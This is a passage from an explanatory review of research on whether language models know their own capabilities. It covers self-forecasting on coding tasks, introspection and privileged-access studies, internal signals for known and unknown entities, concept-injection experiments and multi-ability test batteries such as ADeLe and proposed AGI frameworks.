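In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model read each task and estimated its percentage chance of solving it in one attempt, then tried the task in a separate conversation. The researchers switched reasoning off because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its reasoning before giving the estimate.

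Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at these predictions. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

In a second experiment, a model received nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. The model could solve half the tasks, so on average it would break even by accepting every contract and earn $4.50 with perfect forecasts.

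The instructions told the models to learn from contracts they had accepted and failed. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did so, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers and making a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

Sonnet's profits rose even though it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. Suppose a model solves 70% of the half of tasks it is more confident about and 30% of the other half. It breaks even if it accepts every task, but earns an average of 40 cents per contract if it accepts only the first half. Sonnet already had some ability to rank the tasks, and it began to profit from this once it became more selective.

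Each model was fairly consistent about how high its stated chance of success had to be before it accepted a contract, so Barkan and colleagues attribute poor results mainly to inflated forecasts. After several failures, many of the larger models accepted far fewer contracts, though their stated chances fell only a little. The researchers interpret this as risk aversion. It could also mean that the stated chances were higher than the confidence the models acted on.

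The contracts don't specifically test self-knowledge. To get an even mix, the researchers used 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that none had. A model could therefore earn the full $4.50 by knowing which tasks are hard for language models in general.

### Forecasts during a long task

In the third experiment, ten models tried to fix faults in real software projects, with up to 70 actions per task, and gave a new forecast after each action. As they worked, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they failed. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

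Newer agents had the same problem in early 2026. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder software tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. A separate agent built on the same model forecast whether each attempt would succeed. Before the work started, this agent could read the code but not run it. Later, it could see the work so far or the finished changes.

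| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast, a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average forecast, halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Average forecast, three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average forecast, after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
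| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, so even the best of these forecasts were weak. Seeing the finished work seemed to make them slightly worse, although with only 100 tasks the differences may be due to chance. In one case, the forecaster estimated a 45% probability of success before the work began because it had identified a setting that would be hard to get right. After it read a plausible-looking solution, its estimate rose to 82%, but the solution failed.

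Forecasts fell during the work, but they were almost as low for tasks that succeeded as for tasks that failed. Although Opus 4.5's average forecast at the halfway point was only ten points too high, its AUROC was 0.52, which means its forecasts barely distinguished successes from failures.

The Sonnet models in the earlier study grew more confident as they worked, whereas here confidence fell. The studies used different models, tasks and ways of asking about confidence. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer and told it to look for signs of confusion.

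In forecasts made after the work, telling the forecaster to look for bugs cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus. For GPT, this lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad solutions, so subtracting a fixed amount from its forecasts would have given the same benefit. For Opus and Gemini, confidence fell further on bad solutions than on good ones, which would be a real improvement, but the difference was not statistically significant.

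Neither study covers GPT-6 or the other leading models of late 2026. Overconfidence may have shrunk simply because newer models succeed more often. Their higher success rate explains much of the fall in calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Whether a model can predict itself better than another model can

A model's forecasts of its own success can beat chance just by reflecting how hard the tasks look. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model can use but an outside observer can't. They asked about the model's behaviour rather than whether it would succeed at a task.

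A typical question gave the start of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked what the second letter of the model's continuation would be. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer was "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Other questions asked whether the model's answer would be an even number or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option.

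Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both had to predict the first model's behaviour on types of prompt that hadn't appeared in their training.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy of GPT-4o |
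|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the gap can't be due to one of them being better at prediction in general. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself in the earlier training, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

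The advantage disappeared on some tasks:

- **Giving in to pressure.** Llama predicted whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.
- **Long answers.** Models couldn't beat the most common answer when predicting the length of their response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a main character in their story.
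- **Other kinds of self-knowledge.** The training brought no consistent improvement on most tests of what models know about themselves and their situation.

The researchers suggest self-simulation as an explanation. The model may silently work out the word it would write and then read off the second letter. This fits the failure on long answers, since the model can do that for one word but not for a whole story. Self-simulation would count as privileged access, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that it doesn't require the model to represent anything about its own state. It also wouldn't be enough to forecast success, because a model can predict which answer it will give without being able to predict whether that answer is right.

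*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the further objection that a gap between two models may reflect differences in their training data or in what they learn easily. The two-way comparison only partly answers this, because a close relative of Llama, trained on nearly the same text, might predict Llama almost as well as Llama predicts itself.

Later results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with about 8 billion weights to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read records of their own past behaviour and predicted what they would do next. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28.

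By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in leading models, though it didn't carry over easily from one task to another.

These results are easier to reconcile if privileged access depends on the question. A model may have an advantage when it can quickly work out its own response, but little or none when asked about its general tendencies. The null result with small models also fits the original study, where GPT-3.5's advantage over other models was only 0.8 points and there was no advantage on questions about the effects of hints and pressure.

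### Signals for known and unknown names

Researchers can also look for self-knowledge in a model's internal activity, without relying on what it writes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with Google's small Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate signals, only a few of which are active at once.

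"Do I Know This Entity?" tested a model on facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. It labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. It then looked for signals inside the model that were active for one group of names and not the other as the model read the end of the name.

One signal responded to known names of all four types, and another responded to unknown names. "Michael Jordan" activated the first, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second. The same happened with the film *12 Angry Men* and the invented title *20 Angry Men*.

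Recalling a fact is a separate process. Early parts of the network combine a name's words into one internal representation, and later parts pick out the fact needed to answer the question. The unknown-name signal interferes with the later step by reducing those parts' attention to the name.

To check whether the signals affect behaviour, the researchers changed them. Strengthening the unknown-name signal in the smallest model made it refuse almost every question about unknown names, and could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the signal made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name signal reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist.

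This suggests how a model might make things up. According to a forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default and that signals that a name is known suppress the refusal. Suppose a model has often seen a scientist's name in lists of references but never her date of birth. The model recognises the name, so it doesn't refuse. It can't recall the date, so it writes a plausible one. The invented birthdays in the previous section would fit this pattern.

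The signals are good evidence that a model's state affects whether it declines to answer. But a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer, and almost every model recognises famous names. The signals could therefore mostly track how famous something is, which an outsider could judge just as well.

### Planting a concept in a model

Lindsey tested whether a model's reports depend on its internal state by changing that state. For a word such as "dust", he recorded a Claude model's internal activity as it prepared to answer "Tell me about dust", then subtracted the average activity for other words. He added the resulting pattern to the model's activity in a new conversation, where he told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

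A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, named the right concept and gave a coherent answer. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never reported an injection in 100 trials where nothing had been added.

The 20% is a best case, because Lindsey first searched for the part of the network and the strength that worked best. When the pattern was too weak, the model did not detect it. When it was too strong, the model kept writing about the concept or produced nonsense. Sometimes the pattern clearly affected an answer in which the model denied detecting it. With the pattern for "ocean", for example, the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

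To check whether the added pattern simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey asked unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The pattern didn't make the model say yes more often. To check whether the model reported an injection only because this let it mention the concept, he used a prompt that let it name any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of trials. But when he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the pattern.

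Singh and colleagues argue that a model could pass this test by noticing that something is odd, without knowing that anyone has altered its internal activity. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's original test, often reported these trials as injections. The models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options.

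Outsiders can't alter Claude's internal activity, so the researchers couldn't run this check on it, and Opus 4.1 might have passed. Even crude detection depends on the model's internal state, and Opus also named the concept when it succeeded. But a planted concept is very different from a missing fact or a flawed plan, so a model that detects planted concepts 20% of the time may not detect the other two at all.

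### Its own state or the difficulty of the question

When a model correctly predicts whether it will succeed, it may be drawing on its own internal state, or it may have learned which questions tend to be hard for any model.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found strong support for the difficulty explanation. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict whether it would answer exam questions correctly, and it was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. A record of past successes and failures was more useful than access to the model itself.

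However, an outside model can do well in such a comparison just because models tend to get the same questions right. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models agreed in this sense on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. On those questions, an outside model that could predict only its own success would also predict the other model's.

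The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One type used that model's internal activity as it finished processing the question, and another used a different model's activity on the same question. To separate the two explanations, the researchers scored the predictions only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If only general difficulty mattered, both types should do equally well on these questions.

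On factual questions, the classifier that read the model's own activity did better than the best outside classifier in all nine comparisons, across three models and three sets of questions. The advantage was small, about 5% of the gap between the best outside classifier and a perfect score. It grew in the deeper parts of the network, as one would expect if it came from searching memory. On maths problems there was no advantage, and on one set the outside classifiers usually did better.

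This design is somewhat unfair to the outside classifier because, when the models disagree, any sign that the second model knows the answer suggests the wrong prediction about the first. But such a sign would itself be private information about the second model, so the result is still evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. In maths, the outside classifier did at least as well despite the same disadvantage.

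Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models with different training data had similar results for trivia. Most of what looks like self-knowledge in these forecasts therefore seems to be knowledge of which questions are hard, though information specific to the model seems to help a little when the answer depends on remembering a fact. The evidence comes mainly from models with 7 to 9 billion weights. It shows that the information is present in the network, but not that a model uses it when it outputs a percentage.

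Neither study of coding forecasts ran this kind of test. A researcher could have two agents forecast their own and each other's success, then score only the tasks that exactly one of them completes. If each agent forecast its own results better than the other agent did, general difficulty would not explain the advantage. Programming involves remembering facts and working through problems, so the results for trivia and maths don't settle what such a test would find.

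## Test batteries that cover several abilities at once

Most of the tests so far measure one ability each, using different models and harnesses. They can show that one model learns unfamiliar games quickly and that another states its confidence accurately, but not whether these abilities tend to go together. To find that out, testers have to measure several abilities in the same models. A battery is a set of tests that does this. It gives each model a profile, with a separate score for each ability.

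A profile can also help explain a failure. A model that mistranslates a sentence from an unfamiliar language may have missed a grammatical rule, misread the instructions or lacked a fact about the world, and a single score doesn't show which.

### Rating questions by what they demand

Batteries often group tests by label, so a model's "reasoning" score is its average on the tests labelled as reasoning. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue that such averages mix several abilities and depend on how hard the questions are. For example, a civil service exam that its designers present as a test of logical reasoning also demanded considerable competence on most of the other scales the paper examined.

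ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") is a battery of 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each question separately from 0 to 5+ on 18 scales: 11 for mental abilities, five for areas of knowledge, one for how unusual the question is and one for how long it would take a competent person. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

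Two of the scales are close to generalisation and self-knowledge:

- **Learning and abstraction** covers forming new concepts, finding rules from examples and drawing analogies.
- **Calibrating knowns and unknowns** covers how hard it is to tell whether one knows the answer. Asking whether it can snow at 40°C is level 0. Asking exactly how many hairs Barack Obama had on a particular morning is level 1, because it is obvious that nobody knows. Deciding which diagnoses one can confidently rule out for a patient with fever, fatigue and joint pain is level 4.

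To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers use only questions where no other demand is rated higher. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%.

Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that curve. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would push its average below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

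### One question on four scales

One of the researchers' examples replaces a real word with a nonsense word. In the passage, a zork lives in a tree, eats berries and gathers with other zorks in winter. The solver has to work out that a zork is probably a squirrel and that the word behaves like any other noun. This task has a rating of 3 for learning and abstraction. The other ratings below and the system's abilities are invented.

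| Scale | Question's demand | System's ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and abstraction | 3 | 2 | 27% |
| Verbal comprehension | 2 | 4 | 88% |
| Everyday knowledge | 1 | 4 | 95% |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | 1 | 3 | 88% |

The last column comes from a standard S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^(demand − ability)), which gives 50% when demand and ability are equal. The profile shows that the system reads well enough for the question but is likely to go wrong on abstraction, because the question demands more of it than the system can usually handle.

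Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of combining the scales into one prediction. The best simple formula was a kind of average:

> predicted success = [ average of (chance on each scale)^0.25 ]^4

The formula gives 69% for these four scales. That is probably too optimistic, since good reading can't make up for failing to work out what a zork is. The full version uses all 18 scales and a term for guessing. On real questions, the formula was fairly good at ranking GPT-4o's likely successes above its likely failures (AUROC 0.83), but its calibration error was 0.13.

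### Predicting success on unfamiliar tests

The main predictor does better because it learns from each model's record. It is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it uses the 18 ratings plus a 19th for how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers trained a separate forest for each of 15 models, then tested it on tasks or whole benchmarks left out of its training.

The table gives average AUROCs, weighted towards the more accurate models. For comparison, the last row is for a Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned to predict success from the question text.

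| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The 16 ratings for abilities and knowledge | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Text of the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The ratings were most useful on new benchmarks, where the text-based predictor lost more accuracy. Some of their predictive power comes from features that have little to do with mental ability, such as whether a question is multiple-choice. But the other 16 ratings predicted almost as well without those features, so they are informative too.

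Predictions held up less well for reasoning models. For o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of hard questions, since o1 answered 84% of the battery correctly. The shortage would be worse for the leading models of late 2026.

*Nature* published the ADeLe research in 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe* page reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the 2025 preprint, GPT-4o's AUROC is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. AUROC and accuracy are different measures, so the 88% figure calls for some caution.

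*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe's ratings to estimate a model's risk of failure before it answers. Like the outside predictors in the previous section, this method relies on a record of the model's past results instead of asking the model whether it will succeed, so the model needs no self-knowledge.

### Ten areas from human intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), defines artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems in ten areas, each worth ten points. The areas come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that most modern intelligence tests are based on.

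| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

On-the-spot reasoning is the area closest to generalisation, since it covers problems that learned habits alone can't solve. One of its ten points, which GPT-5 didn't earn, is for working out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback on each attempt, much as a player works out a game in ARC-AGI-3.

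The memory areas cover parts of learning and self-knowledge. The area for storing new memories tests whether a system retains what it learns from one session to the next, such as the plot of a draft novel it read the day before. The area for retrieving memories includes four points for not making things up, and neither model earned any. The battery doesn't score how confident a system says it is.

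These scores are out of date as a guide to current models, but researchers still use them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its figures for a leading model from the 2025 results.

The total score is less informative than the profile of scores across the ten abilities. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weights let a system earn nine points for speed even if it cannot retain anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes other ways of averaging that account for how abilities depend on one another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because its memory score is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile.

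The battery is a list of tasks with examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but two graders could give the same system different totals.

### Google DeepMind's framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier batteries for covering too little of human cognition and lacking solid human baselines. Its framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, covers ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

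Learning has six parts: forming concepts, associating things that occur together, learning from rewards, learning by watching others, acquiring skills through practice, and learning languages. The researchers want systems to use what they learn within a conversation and also retain it afterwards.

Metacognition has three:

- **Knowledge** of one's own limits, memory, ways of learning and habits. Binder and colleagues' test of whether models can predict their own behaviour would fit here.
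- **Monitoring**, which includes calibrated confidence, noticing errors, remembering where a piece of information came from, and judging how well one has learned something.
- **Control**, which means acting on that knowledge, for instance by correcting a mistake or by moving on from material one already knows well.

Most tests measure sample efficiency and self-knowledge separately. Asking a model to judge its own learning would combine them. A tester could give the model eight examples of a new rule, ask whether it needs more, and check whether its answer was right.

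The framework calls for private tasks that an independent party has checked. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, and a system's score would be the percentage of these adults it beats. This would avoid the problem with ARC-AGI's "100%" human score.

The paper doesn't score any real system, and its three sample profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) therefore announced a public contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, to build tests that fill these gaps.

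The two AGI batteries treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard some of the same tools as "capability contortions", which use a strength to hide a weakness. Their examples are using a very long prompt in place of lasting memory and web search in place of reliable recall. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, with and without OpenAI's memory features, show how much such aids can affect results.

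### Whether human categories fit machines

Psychologists arrived at the Cattell–Horn–Carroll categories by testing large numbers of people and finding which scores rose and fell together. Language models' scores may not follow the same pattern. A model can take in a whole book in its prompt, far more than a person can hold in working memory, and still fail a puzzle that most people find easy.

Zhou and colleagues think that categories such as reasoning and comprehension make sense for machines, but that "working memory" and "processing speed" reveal little about them. Those two areas make up a fifth of the Hendrycks score. Researchers also cannot simply repeat the psychologists' method on language models, because the groupings of abilities change as new models appear. Two such analyses, only months apart, found different groupings.

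Researchers who start from the same theory of human abilities choose different parts of it. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) keeps four mental abilities and gives sensorimotor ability half the weight, so a model with no body could score at most 50%.

Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They expect that some human abilities won't matter for machines, and they point out that machines already have some abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They reply that the framework measures what a system can do, whatever mechanism it uses. This seems right for comparing machines with people, since an assistant that can't remember last week's instructions is at a disadvantage whether or not its memory works like a person's.

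The reply is weaker when a tester wants to know why a system failed. A puzzle that isolates abstract reasoning in people may not do so in a model. Claude, for example, solved a colour puzzle by sorting the colours' code numbers.

The case for ADeLe's scales is that they predict success on unfamiliar tests. This is good evidence that the ratings are useful, but a scale can predict well without measuring the ability it is named after. "Calibrating knowns and unknowns" was among the six most useful ratings, yet a model's score on it depends on how many questions the model answers correctly, so the scale may mostly pick out questions that are hard for other reasons. A proper test of self-knowledge would compare the model's answers with its stated confidence or its decisions to abstain.

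### Whether the abilities rise together

The ADeLe profiles suggest that these abilities can improve separately. Models trained for reasoning did better on learning and abstraction, but scores for calibrating knowns and unknowns varied little across the 15 models.

Zhou and colleagues also report a strong correlation between learning and abstraction and the metacognition scales, measured across the demands of questions rather than the abilities of models. This overlap makes the profiles harder to interpret, because a question rated 4 on both scales can count towards both abilities. Models' scores for the two abilities would therefore tend to correlate even if the abilities were unrelated.

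From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 points, while the scores for storing new memories and avoiding made-up answers stayed at 0. Better reasoning evidently didn't bring large gains in the other two abilities, though such coarse scores could miss small improvements, and two models from one company can't establish a correlation. Şenol and colleagues found that calibration and abstention, both part of self-knowledge, can also diverge.

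A larger sample could mislead in the other direction. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which many capabilities correlated strongly with pretraining compute, so almost any two abilities would seem related in a sample that mixes small and large models. A more informative study would compare models of similar overall ability and test whether those that learn from fewer examples also judge their own answers better. These batteries don't yet supply the data for that. Neither ADeLe nor the Hendrycks battery counts how many examples a model needs, and Google DeepMind's six kinds of learning don't include learning efficiently.
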